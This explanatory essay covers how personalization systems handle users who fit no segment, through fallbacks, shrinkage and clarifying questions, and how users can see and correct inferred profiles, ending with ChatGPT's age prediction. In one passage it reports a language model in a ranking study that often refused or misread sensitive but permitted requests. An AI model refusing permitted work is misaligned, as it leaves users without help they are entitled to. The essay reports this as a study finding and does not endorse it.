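Detecting a misfit from weak signals such as rephrasing takes many replies. Suppose users rephrase after 20 percent of replies if their segment fits and after 30 percent if it doesn't. Each rephrasing then multiplies the odds of a misfit by 1.5, and each reply without one multiplies them by 0.875. The system would need more than 100 replies on average to gather evidence of 20 to 1 for a misfit, compared with about 15 direct choices.

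Some people also rephrase often because their requests are vague, whatever segment they are in. To allow for this, the system could compare how often the same person rephrases after the segment model's answers and after the general model's. But it would need about 290 replies from each model to reliably detect a difference between 30 and 20 percent. So for most users, a rise in rephrasing or editing is a better reason to offer a choice between two answers than to abandon the segment.

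## Choosing what to serve when no segment fits

When a system no longer relies on a user's segment, it needs a fallback, meaning something else to serve. None of the usual fallbacks suits everyone. Some help people between segments but not outliers, and others need more data than the user has supplied.

### The general model leans towards the majority

The general model is usually the cheapest fallback, and it needs no information about the user. It can also be hard to improve on, as Zhang and colleagues found with human raters. Some services need such an option anyway, because EU law requires the largest online platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling.

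In the worked example, the general model looked like a fair compromise because the two segments were equally large. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the chatbot's users belong to segment A, which wants short and simple answers, and 20 percent to segment B, which wants long and technical ones. The average user is then at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 on each scale, so the general model moves from (5,5) to (3.2, 3.2). The loss for the user at (5,5) rises from 0 to 6.48. The user at (3,9) has a loss of 33.68 under the general model, compared with 26 under B, so switching this user from B to the general model would serve them worse.

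The general model now beats both segment models for users whose two scores add up to between 5.2 and 11.2. About 20 percent of A's members fall in that range, but only about 3 in 10,000 of B's do. A default that looks neutral therefore favors the majority and offers the least to unusual people who are closer to the minority.

The same thing can happen when the segments are equal in size. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) points out that a general model trained on pooled data gives more weight to people who supply more of it. If A's members write four times as much as B's, the general model again ends up at (3.2, 3.2).

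A builder can correct for this by counting every person equally, or by counting every segment equally, which would put the default back at (5,5). But the result of weighting segments equally depends on how the builder drew them. If A were split into two segments with nearly the same centre, the default would move to about (4,4). Measuring the fallback's loss among the users who would receive it is safer than assuming that any average is neutral.

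### What a blend of segments can reach

A blend mixes the segment models in proportions that differ from user to user. In the simplest version, each model's proportion is the probability that the user belongs to its segment. The table shows the loss for three users when segment A has 80 percent of the population.

| User (length, technicality) | Better segment model | General model | Blend by membership probability | Best possible blend |
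|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5), medium on both | 18 | 6.48 | 6.48 | 0 |
| (2,8), short and technical | 36 | 24.48 | 24.48 | 18 |
| (3,9), short and very technical | 26 | 33.68 | 26 | 18 |

The first two users are exactly halfway between the centres, so their choices favour neither segment. Their membership probabilities therefore equal the segments' relative sizes, and the blend is identical to the general model. The user at (3,9) belongs to B with a probability above 0.9999, so that user's blend is almost identical to B's model.

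Other proportions work better, as the last column shows, but every blend of A and B lies on the straight line between (2,2) and (8,8), where answers are as technical as they are long. The point on that line nearest the user at (3,9) is (6,6). No blend can produce short, technical answers, because neither segment model does.

A system has to learn good proportions from the user's own choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a library of 16 to 29 small expert models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. The user picks between pairs of outputs, and the system estimates how much each measure matters to them. It then merges the experts in those proportions. If it has no choices to learn from, it merges them equally.

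After 100 choices per simulated user, judges preferred the personal blend to the equal one in 92 percent of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77 percent for image captions and 64 percent for stories. These figures may be too high, because the same language model played the user and judged the results. A version that didn't pull the proportions towards the equal blend often produced outputs that the simulated users liked better, possibly because the pull kept the blends of users with strong tastes too close to equal. However, that version's proportions varied more from one sample of choices to another.

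Results on choices from real people are less encouraging. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several personalized reward models on data from 1,287 people in PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings described earlier, with about six dialogues per person. A method that treats each person as a mixture of a few typical users correctly predicted 61.5 percent of choices, while a general reward model predicted 64.4 percent. The mixture method also did worse than the general model on a set of summaries, where each person had up to 150 training examples.

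Tests on simulated users can hide this weakness. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) creates users by mixing ten existing reward models in random proportions. Their preferences vary enough that the most popular of eight answers wins a majority for only about half of the prompts. But a system that blends the same ten models could fit every one of these users, so such a test contains nobody like the user at (3,9).

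### Fitting a model to the person

A personal model could in principle serve any user, including an outlier. The difficulty is that one person's data are usually sparse and noisy. Shrinkage deals with this by starting from the segment's average and moving towards the user's own average as evidence accumulates:

estimate = segment average + weight × (user's average − segment average)

weight = nT / (nT + S)

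Here n is the number of observations of the user, T is the variance of true tastes among users in the segment, and S is the variance of the noise in one observation. The user's own data gets more weight when there are more observations, when true tastes within the segment vary more, or when each observation is less noisy.

Suppose a user is in a segment whose members want an answer length of 2 on average, but the user's own requests have averaged 8. The noise variance is 4.

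| Observations (n) | Variance between users (T) | Weight on the user's data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9 | 7.4 |

A builder can estimate T from the data. Suppose users' averages over four conversations have a variance of 2. If noise has a variance of 4 per conversation, it accounts for 4/4 = 1 of that, and the remaining 1 is the estimate of T, the real variation between users. Hull and Kolesár (2026) review this approach in *Shrink Responsibly*, for economists who compare teachers, schools and hospitals. They explain that shrinkage improves accuracy overall but understates how far true outliers are from the average.

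In the example, with four observations and T = 1, the expected squared error is 1 if the system uses either the user's average or the segment's average alone. Shrinkage halves it to 0.5. But users whose true taste is more than about 1.7 points from the segment's average would do better if the system used only their own average. They make up about 8 percent of the segment if tastes follow a bell curve. For a user who truly wants a length of 8, shrinkage raises the expected squared error from 1 to 9.25.

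Hull and Kolesár recommend shrinkage for repeated decisions about many people or institutions, but say that estimating one particular teacher's effect doesn't require it. A builder concerned about a single user therefore can't justify shrinkage by its average benefit alone. Hull and Kolesár also warn that the standard formula assumes no link between people's true values and the precision of the estimates. Heavy users of a chatbot may want more technical answers than occasional users, in which case the system should shrink each user's estimate towards the average for people who use it about as much.

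### Giving outliers more room

The best-known example is the baseball player Roberto Clemente. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used 18 players' first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Clemente averaged 0.400 in those at bats, far above the group's 0.265. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, report that shrinkage toward the group average lowered his prediction to 0.290, but he averaged 0.346 over the rest of the season.

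Shrinkage put Clemente's batting average 0.056 too low, and his own early record put it 0.054 too high, both large errors. An outlier's estimate should be shrunk less, but using no shrinkage at all means taking a lucky start at face value.

Assuming a wider prior can weaken the shrinkage. A prior is an assumption about how tastes are distributed before the system has seen any data from the user. Raising T from 1 to 9 brought the estimate in the table much closer to the user's own average, but the change applies equally to everyone in the segment. If the true variance is 1 and the builder assumes 9, the expected squared error across the segment rises from 0.5 to 0.82, which loses most of the benefit of shrinkage.

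A single extreme person can cause this by accident, because they increase the estimate of T. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) notes that Efron and Morris deliberately included Clemente as an extreme case. Making his record even better in the data reduced the shrinkage for all 18 players.

Pericchi and Pérez instead recommend a prior with heavy tails, under which most people are close to the average but a few may be very far from it. One option is the Cauchy distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but thins out far more slowly. If it replaces the bell curve in the example above, with the middle half of users in the same range and four observations per user, a user whose average is 3 gets an estimate of about 2.4, close to the 2.5 under the bell curve. A user whose average is 8 gets about 7.6 instead of 5. On the baseball data, heavy-tailed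 priors reduced the prediction error by up to 7 percent, though 18 players are too few to show how much other systems would gain.

So outliers need a wider prior, but the extra width should be in the tails.

The segment can also be the wrong starting point. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012), in *Reversing the Stein Effect*, warn that shrinking an estimate towards a target picked from the same data, without reliable knowledge of the true value, is likely to increase the error. Suppose a user wants a length of 5, but their first four conversations average 6. The system assigns them to segment B, whose average is 8, and shrinkage moves the estimate to 7, further from the truth. Shrinking towards the average of all users would have given 5.9 if the segments were equally large. A system that doubts the assignment should therefore start from the general model.

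### How well personal models have worked

Mansour and colleagues tested several ways to combine shared and personal models. In the most direct, the system takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions, with a separate weight for each person:

prediction = weight × personal model + (1 − weight) × shared model

The shared model can be the general model or a segment's model. In a simulation with 100 users in four real clusters, segment models alone did best when each user had very little data, and the mixture did best when each user had a lot.

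They also tested the methods on handwritten characters from 3,400 people. For 900 people whose writing was not used to train the shared models, the general model recognized 84.1 percent of characters and the better of two segment models recognized 88.8 percent. Adapting the general model to each person's writing raised accuracy to 90.3 percent, and starting from a segment model instead brought no further gain. This suggests that, for a user who fits no segment, the system can skip the segments and adapt the general model. These figures are averages, so adaptation may have made recognition worse for some people.

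Preferences are harder to learn than handwriting. On PRISM, the best method Cai and colleagues tested was their own. It predicted 65.3 percent of choices correctly, less than a percentage point better than the general model. Their method works somewhat like shrinkage. Training finds a starting point from which a model can adapt quickly, and the system then adjusts a few weights for each new user. In a version that learned each user's weights without this shared starting point, accuracy fell from 64.8 to 63.1 percent, below the general model.

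Their method averaged only 38 percent accuracy for the tenth of users it served worst, which is worse than guessing. Chance could explain much of this. If a model were right 65 percent of the time for everyone and each person supplied ten test choices, it would still average about 37 percent for the lowest-scoring tenth. The method gave extra weight in training to people who were hard to predict, but this raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by less than a percentage point.

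A personal model can also be a list of facts about the user that a chatbot reads before it answers. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in such lists are common. They trained a small model to flag facts that a user's conversations didn't support and sent those back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, this raised the share that people accepted from 58 to over 90 percent.

### Asking the user

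Asking users what they want can work even when no segment fits them. Suppose the chatbot asks how long and how technical its responses should be, and the user's answer to each question is off by about one point. The expected loss is then 2 for any user, including the one at (3,9), whose loss was 18 even with the best blend.

People seem to welcome a question when the system has reason to be unsure. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators saw conversations in five languages and chose between possible replies. When a user's preference was clear, they chose a reply that acted on it 90 percent of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so 8.5 percent of the time, and 82 percent of the time they chose a reply that asked what the user wanted, checked an earlier preference, or offered options. The annotators were judging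 other people's conversations, so they didn't experience the annoyance of being asked repeatedly.

Across eight language models, 59 percent of replies in uncertain cases mainly acted on the old preference, and only 18 percent mainly asked a question. When given options, half of them suitable, the models chose a suitable reply 82 percent of the time, but they wrote one only 37 percent of the time. When told which kind of reply to give, they complied in 95 percent of cases. A builder can therefore use a separate rule, such as the running total from the previous section, to decide when to ask, and instruct the model accordingly.

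A poor question can leave the user worse off than no personalization. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on simulated users with no history. The models could ask up to five questions but asked 1.42 on average. In 29 percent of cases, the resulting answer matched the user's preferences less well than a generic one. Personalizing also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.5 percent. The simulated users answered only what the model asked, whereas a real person might have volunteered what mattered.

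A user's answer to a question may apply only to the current task. The same paper describes someone who wants technical terms while studying medicine but plain language in an emergency of their own. A system should be cautious about turning one reply into a permanent setting. It also can't rely on asking if people have a reason to lie or don't know what they need, as most patients don't when choosing between drugs.

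### The most protective setting

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a system can fall back on the setting that limits the worst harm. OpenAI does this when it is unsure whether a ChatGPT user is an adult. This fallback helps people who need protection but whose behaviour doesn't show it.

The burden falls on users who don't need protection. If failing to protect someone is 99 times as harmful as restricting someone needlessly, minimizing expected harm means restricting anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of needing protection. About 99 in 100 users just above that threshold don't need it.

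A protective default will restrict unusual people disproportionately, because their segment is most often uncertain. The detector described in the section on recommender systems flagged 80 percent of misfits and 10 percent of other users, so a service that restricted everyone it flagged would restrict misfits eight times as often as others. More data may not resolve the uncertainty for users who lie between segments. Users therefore need a way to leave the protective default that doesn't depend on their starting to resemble a segment.

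In some cases, such as the stroke example, no setting is protective. Similarly, a chatbot that withholds information about drug doses may protect one person but endanger a nurse who needs it quickly.

### Referral to a human

A human reviewer can ask follow-up questions, notice facts nobody planned for, and sometimes order a new measurement. Referring a user to a reviewer is therefore most useful when the stakes are high and the missing information can be obtained. It helps little when the reviewer sees only the same few scores as the system, and the system still has to serve something while the user waits.

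The system must also recognize when to refer. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Fallback*, using small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that might handle a customer's request. The list always included a fallback, "Other", for anything the regular options didn't cover. Each text appeared in two versions of the task, one with its category among 15 regular options and one with that category moved into the fallback, which made "Other" the right choice.

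A model called Intern often failed to choose the fallback when it should have, even when it could identify what a text was about. It had to sort 500 questions using a list of 50 possible categories. In a separate test, it had named the right category for 329 of those questions. On those 329, it chose correctly 97.9 percent of the time when the category was a regular option, but only 23.1 percent of the time when the category belonged to the fallback.

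This is close to a worst case and comes from one wording, which defined the fallback as everything the other options left out. Over all 500 questions, Intern chose the fallback correctly 22.6 percent of the time with that wording and 59.4 percent when the instructions listed the fallback's categories. For Kev, another model of the same size, the corresponding figures were 74 and 88 percent, and it scored more than 92 percent on two other datasets.

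Lowering the threshold for choosing the fallback increased the share of cases needing it that Intern identified from 22.6 to 75.6 percent. It also increased unnecessary fallbacks from 1.4 to 20.6 percent of the cases that didn't need one. If a service with these rates received 1,000 requests, 50 of which needed a human, the lower threshold would send about 38 of those 50 to a human instead of 11. It would also send about 196 of the other 950 requests to a human instead of 13.

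Intern did better when it only named the category and ordinary code looked up where that category belonged. It was then right in both versions of the task for 65.8 percent of questions, compared with 21 percent when it chose directly. Xie and colleagues also had four models decide whether to pass a question to a stronger system, given estimates of quality and cost. None chose correctly in both versions of any question. When the researchers did the arithmetic for them, two of the four were right every time.

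These experiments used texts that each had one correct category. A user who fits no segment has no correct category, so the percentages don't carry over to users. But builders probably still shouldn't rely on a model to choose "none of these" from a list of segments. It is safer to calculate how well the best segment fits and use a fixed rule to decide when to fall back.

### Matching the fallback to the case

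The fallbacks can be combined. A chatbot can use the general model while it waits for the user to answer a question, then shift to a personal model as the user makes more choices. The table gives a starting point for each combination of stakes and data.

| Stakes | Few choices or measurements from the user | Many choices or measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as film suggestions | general model, after checking its loss among flagged users | blend learned from the user's choices if they lie between segments; personal model with a heavy-tailed prior if they are an outlier |
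| Moderate, such as a chatbot's style of answering | one or two questions, with the general model until the user replies | personal model, with a question when recent choices conflict |
| High, with one clearly safer option | protective setting, with a quick way to challenge it | protective setting until the evidence is strong or a human has reviewed the case |
| High, with no clearly safer option, such as a choice of treatment | referral to a human, who can order further measurements | prediction from the person's own measurements, with a human making the decision |

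## Letting people see and correct their segment

A system can take more than a hundred replies to detect a poor fit from a user's behaviour. A user who can see their segment may notice the mistake at once and, if the system lets them, correct it in seconds.

### The five steps of a correction

A correction works only if the user learns that the system has assigned them a segment, sees the segment described in plain words, can change it, sees what the change does, and later finds the change still in effect. If each of these five steps works for 80 percent of the users who reach it, only about a third of users end up with a lasting correction.

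Many people never correct an error about themselves because nothing reveals it to them. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person looked into the result.

The wording matters because people can easily accept or reject a description such as "prefers short, simple answers" but can't judge a label such as "segment 4". Showing the evidence behind the description helps too. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history, lists what a language model could infer from it, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They reacted with more curiosity than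 distress, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of these misrepresented the person, and others were accurate but revealed things the person didn't want the system to know or disclose.

The participants also wanted different remedies, so a delete button alone would not satisfy all of them. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed. Others would keep accurate inferences but wanted to limit who could use them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them.

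A correction lasts only if the system stores it separately from its own inferences and gives it priority over them. Otherwise a long history can outweigh it, as with the chatbot user whose preferences changed after 90 conversations.

### Why a menu of segments isn't enough

The simplest control lets the user choose from a list of the existing segments. The table compares it with two alternatives for the chatbot in the worked example, where the two segments are equally large. A user who switches segmentation off gets the general model. The last column uses the earlier estimate of the loss when the chatbot asks users what they want.

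| User (length, technicality) | Loss with the best segment on the menu | Loss with segmentation off | Loss with own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,7), wrongly placed in A | 1 | 13 | about 2 |
| (5,5), medium on both | 18 | 0 | about 2 |
| (3,9), short and very technical | 26 | 20 | about 2 |

The menu is the best option for the misassigned user, who can switch to the right segment with one click. It doesn't help the users at (5,5) and (3,9), because no segment on it suits them. Turning personalization off solves the problem for the user at (5,5) but helps the user at (3,9) much less. That user needs a way to describe what they want.

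An off switch is still worth having because users don't have to explain why they're using it and, judging by the human ratings Zhang and colleagues collected, may lose little by using it. It shouldn't erase settings the user chose deliberately.

### A dashboard for a chatbot's guesses

TalkTuner is a research prototype that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them while they talk to it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the prototype, which is built on Llama 2, an open language model from 2023. The researchers used 13,900 invented conversations to train probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside the network. The probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the dashboard shows each estimate with a confidence percentage.

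A user who disagrees can pin an attribute to a different value. The system then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal state, which pushes it towards treating the user as, say, a man. The chatbot then rewrites its answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 questions for each attribute. Given two answers written for contrasting groups, GPT-4 correctly matched them to the groups 93 to 100 percent of the time, so the control did change the answers.

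The estimates were less reliable with real people than on invented conversations, where the best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. When 19 volunteers used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine, accuracy on age, gender and education averaged 78 percent after six turns. Over all turns, it was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. A sample of 8 men and 11 women is too small to establish that gap, but if it holds in general, women would have about 1.4 times as many errors to correct.

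The volunteers liked the dashboard, rating their wish to see the chatbot's estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. They were an unusual group, since 16 of the 19 were students or researchers and nine had doctorates. Five said the estimates were uncomfortable to see, though participants generally preferred seeing them to having them hidden.

The controls also exposed faults that correcting a user's label would not fix. When one volunteer set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the ten-day trip he had asked for to eight days. A woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better settings "didn't actually match my profile". The chatbot could have classified her correctly and still given her worse answers, so she needed a better model for her group or an answer that ignored gender.

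Some users could not describe themselves accurately. Chen and colleagues planned a non-binary option but dropped it because the invented conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation. They note that the system estimates "male" and "female" separately, so it can represent someone as neither or both. They did not test whether those settings produce suitable answers.

### Choosing whether to share group data

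A different design lets people decide whether to give a system their group data. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, call such designs participatory systems and set two conditions for them. Disclosing a trait must improve expected accuracy for people with that trait, and people who withhold everything must get predictions at least as accurate as the general model's.

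The simplest version lets people choose between the personalized model and the general one. In a sequential version, people can report one trait at a time, after seeing the expected gain from each. In a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, for example, HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over see that reporting their age should lower the error rate by 21.5 percentage points. For those under 30, reporting their age brings no gain, so the system removes that option. The builder tests each option on separate data and removes those that don't reliably improve predictions.

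Joren and colleagues tried this on six clinical datasets. The sequential version and a similar one that offers all the options at once had the lowest overall error on every dataset. For deaths in intensive care, the error rate fell from 20.4 percent with an ordinary personalized model to 11.1 percent. For lung cancer, it fell only from 19.6 to 18.9 percent.

Most of this improvement came from giving the system several models to choose from for each group. When patients could only opt in or out of the ordinary personalized model, the error rate stayed at 20.4 percent for intensive care and fell to 19.5 percent for lung cancer, but having the choice still protected them. On the lung cancer data, personalization did not reliably help any group, so the simplest system collected nobody's age or sex.

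The protection is incomplete. On one of two heart datasets, the fuller versions still left one group with a significantly higher error rate than the general model did. The expected gain is also a group average, which can mislead someone unlike the rest of the group. In the chatbot example, a participatory system would correctly report that members of segment B can expect their loss to fall from 20 to 2 on average. If the user at (3,9) accepted the offer, their loss would rise from 20 to 26. A builder could reduce this risk by using the user's own choices to estimate their gain, once there are enough of them.

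Nobody tested these systems with patients deciding what to reveal. The experiments assumed that people would report a trait whenever it improved their predictions, though some may refuse because they value their privacy or misunderstand the gain. Joren and colleagues also warn that people who opt out will be missing from any group data collected later, so a builder who retrains on those data may overlook them.

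### Profiles that people edit in their own words

A recommender can avoid fixed categories by keeping a short written profile of each user, such as "enjoys slow mysteries, avoids graphic violence", and using it to choose films instead of relying on a segment or a list of numbers. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) made an early case that such profiles could give people more control. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a method that generates the profile from a person's own reviews, so the user only has to adjust it. It also argues that text is closer than a set of tags to how people describe what they like.

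*Audio Prototypical Network For Controllable Music Recommendation* (2025) points out that people may find it hard to put their taste in music or fashion into words, and that sounds or pictures might suit those fields better than text. A readable profile can also expose private tastes to anyone who gains access to it, so *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) recommends treating it as personal data.

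Editing the text of a profile doesn't guarantee that the recommendations will change to match. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested this with film histories from MovieLens. They added a sentence to a profile asking for more or less of something, then had a small language model rank 100 films, half of which contained it. They measured the chance that a film containing it ranked above one that didn't.

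| Edit to the profile | Change for genres, such as mystery | Change for specific content, such as a dog dying |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for more | up 11.0 points | up 3.2 points |
| Asks for less | down 6.5 points | down 1.7 points |
| Asks for less, and the ranker knows which films contain it | down 15.0 points | down 17.2 points |

The edits worked least well for specific requests, which are the main reason to offer free text instead of a menu. The last row suggests this was because the model often lacked information about which films contained the thing the user wanted to avoid. With that information, specific requests worked even better than genre requests. A builder may therefore gain more from improving the film descriptions than from improving the editing page.

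Two other failures would be hard for a user to understand. A faster ranking method, which compares the profile's text with each film's description, recommended more of something when asked for less of it, probably because any mention of a topic made the profile resemble films about it. The language model also often refused or misread requests about sensitive subjects, so Zhou and colleagues left 53 of 128 content warnings out of their main results. They made all the edits automatically and did not measure whether the effects lasted.

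### Edits that take effect in a working service

People have long complained about controls that have no visible effect. In its 2022 report *Does This Button Work?*, Mozilla called YouTube's user controls ineffective. Instagram's Your Algorithm page now lets people see a list of their inferred interests, add new ones and remove others. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe the system behind that page, which also runs on Facebook, in *CLEAR*. They work for Meta, which owns both platforms, so they had data that outsiders lack but also an interest in a good result.

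In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5 percent of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent reflected things they had watched without personal interest, and 29 percent reflected passing interests. Viewing records alone can't easily reveal these mistakes.

The 88.5 percent doesn't count interests missing from the list. The system displays an inferred interest only if at least three past actions support it. In a test against a reference list written by a language model, this rule raised the share of retained interests that matched the reference list from 69.9 to 77.4 percent, but it lowered the share of the reference list that the system retained from 46.2 to 28.7 percent. A person with an uncommon interest may therefore see a list that is accurate but leaves out what matters most to them. Interests that users add themselves don't need supporting actions,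 so being able to add interests is at least as important as being able to delete them.

On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6 percent of the interests they added. Some of these matches would have happened anyway. In a randomized comparison with a slightly narrower measure, the special handling of added interests accounted for 33.5 percentage points. The largest part of that gain, 13.7 points, came from searching for new videos on the topic instead of only reordering those the system had already selected. Someone with a rare taste depends on that search because the videos already selected may include nothing suitable.

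Users' additions and removals stay in place when the system later updates its inferences. An improved filter made removed interests 11.8 percent less likely to reappear on the same day, but Guo and colleagues don't report how often they still reappeared, so it is hard to judge how well removal works. People liked 11.55 percent of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90 percent of other recommendations, but they also skipped more of the matching videos and watched them for 10 percent less time.

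### What chatbots remember and what users can change

Chatbots mostly store facts and preferences about users, not named segments, but these memories can determine how a chatbot treats someone. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had obtained their data under European law and donated them. Only 4 percent followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a share of 4.6 percent among 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's statement to users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Dash and colleagues judged that 84 percent of the memories in their sample had a direct basis in what the user had written.

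Tom's Guide reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that ChatGPT now updates its inferences about users in the background, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. According to OpenAI's help page, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it by typing a correction or highlighting a passage to change. A list of sources may appear below an answer that draws on personal information.

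The page also describes several limits. The summary may not include everything the memory can draw on. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the AI refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source, and deleting the whole summary doesn't delete past chats. Users who correct the summary therefore can't be sure they have corrected everything that affects the answers. If a service also sorts users into segments, it should redo the assignment when a user corrects a fact. Otherwise, the user will remain in a segment chosen using the incorrect fact.

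Asking a chatbot to forget or change something can fail completely. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems that developers can attach to AI agents. The best, the researchers' own prototype, erased 47 of 100 facts on request. Another erased 19, and the other three erased none. No system carried out more than 6 of 164 requests to change a fact. The test for changes was strict, because the agent also had to update facts that depended on the changed one and stop mentioning the old version. Some of the systems had no way to delete a memory through an ordinary request, at least as connected in the study. The study did not cover ChatGPT's built-in memory.

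A rule set in advance worked better. When the prototype screened incoming facts against instructions such as not to keep health information, it later recalled at most 15.6 percent of the forbidden facts, compared with up to 100 percent without screening. The rule also blocked some permitted facts, reducing recall of those from 100 to 84.5 percent. Many users would probably accept that loss for something as sensitive as health.

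### What the law gives

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers several of the steps. Article 15 lets people get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which is how Dash and colleagues' participants got their ChatGPT records. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 21 lets them object to some uses of their data, and if they object to being profiled for direct marketing, the company must always stop.

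Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This would normally cover an automated loan refusal but not a poor film recommendation. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human review and contest the result.

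The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer an option that doesn't use profiling. California's privacy law includes a right to correct inaccurate personal information. Under rules the state approved in 2025, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must also notify people, give them access to information and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

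These rights are most useful to misassigned users. If a system labels a woman as male, she can show that the label is false. The chatbot user at (5,5) would find it much harder to prove that "prefers short, simple answers" is inaccurate, because it is partly true. That user can object or opt out, but none of these laws requires a company to build a model that suits them.

Huq doubts that a general right to a human decision is the best remedy, partly because human decisions can be worse. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective program for finding dangerous water pipes after public pressure, and the people who took over the choices found far fewer. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision." Calibration usually means that about 30 percent of people given a 30 percent risk have the predicted outcome. Because this is an average, a system could meet it while being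 badly wrong about a few unusual people, who would still need a way to present facts that the system had not considered.

### Who does the work

A fair objection is that correction gives extra work to the people the system already serves badly. Someone who fits no segment has to find the settings page, work out what is wrong and explain it, perhaps for every service they use, while someone in a suitable segment never has to open the settings. The most effective edits can also take the most effort. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, rewriting the whole profile changed the recommendations more than adding a sentence did, but a person would have to reread and revise all of it.

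Correcting a segment can be unpleasant as well as slow. One TalkTuner volunteer pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark their own status as "low". The chatbot could avoid this by asking what the user wants from the answer, such as cheaper options, instead of asking about the user. This would also work for a rich person who wants to save money.

Without a control, though, people often do more work. One volunteer preferred clicking a button to typing out the same personal details "over and over again". The objection is therefore strongest against corrections that are hard to find or don't last. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should stop developers from burying memory controls in a settings menu.

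Even a good control helps few people if few use it. Suppose a service has 50,000 users who fit no segment. If a tenth of them open the settings and the correction works for 80 percent of those, it helps 4,000 people and leaves out 46,000. The builder therefore still has to search for misfits, but users' corrections can improve that search. If many people make the same change, the builder should check whether similar users who haven't made it would also benefit and, if so, offer it to them with a single question.

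## A worked case: age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT divides users into two segments, adults and teenagers, and applies different rules to each. Since January 2026, OpenAI has restricted accounts that a model predicts belong to people under 18. OpenAI explains fairly thoroughly how the system works and how to correct a wrong prediction, but publishes very little about how often the predictions are wrong.

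### Two sets of rules

OpenAI launched the current teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. It automatically applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media group Common Sense Media, tested this version and describes it in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. Two OpenAI pages, *Strong Teen Safety Protections* and *ChatGPT for Teens*, list most of the differences below.

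| | Adult version | Teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as graphic violence, romantic role play or extreme dieting | standard safeguards, with an optional extra filter | extra safeguards that the teenager can't turn off |
| Homework | ordinary answers | reminders that may suggest working through the problem step by step |
| Advertisements | possible on the Free and Go plans | none |
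| Safe search in OpenAI's Atlas browser | some adults can turn it on or off | on by default |

These segments are constructed, because people's needs don't change suddenly on their eighteenth birthday. A 17-year-old may have more in common with an 18-year-old than with a 13-year-old, but is grouped with the 13-year-old under the rules. Adults who want more protection can turn on the extra filter, although OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* warns that this restores only some of the teen safeguards. A mature 17-year-old has no equivalent way to loosen the rules.

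A person's age has a correct value, unlike a preference for short answers, so an adult in the teen version has been misassigned.

### How the system predicts age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and their stated age. A help page from November 2026, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

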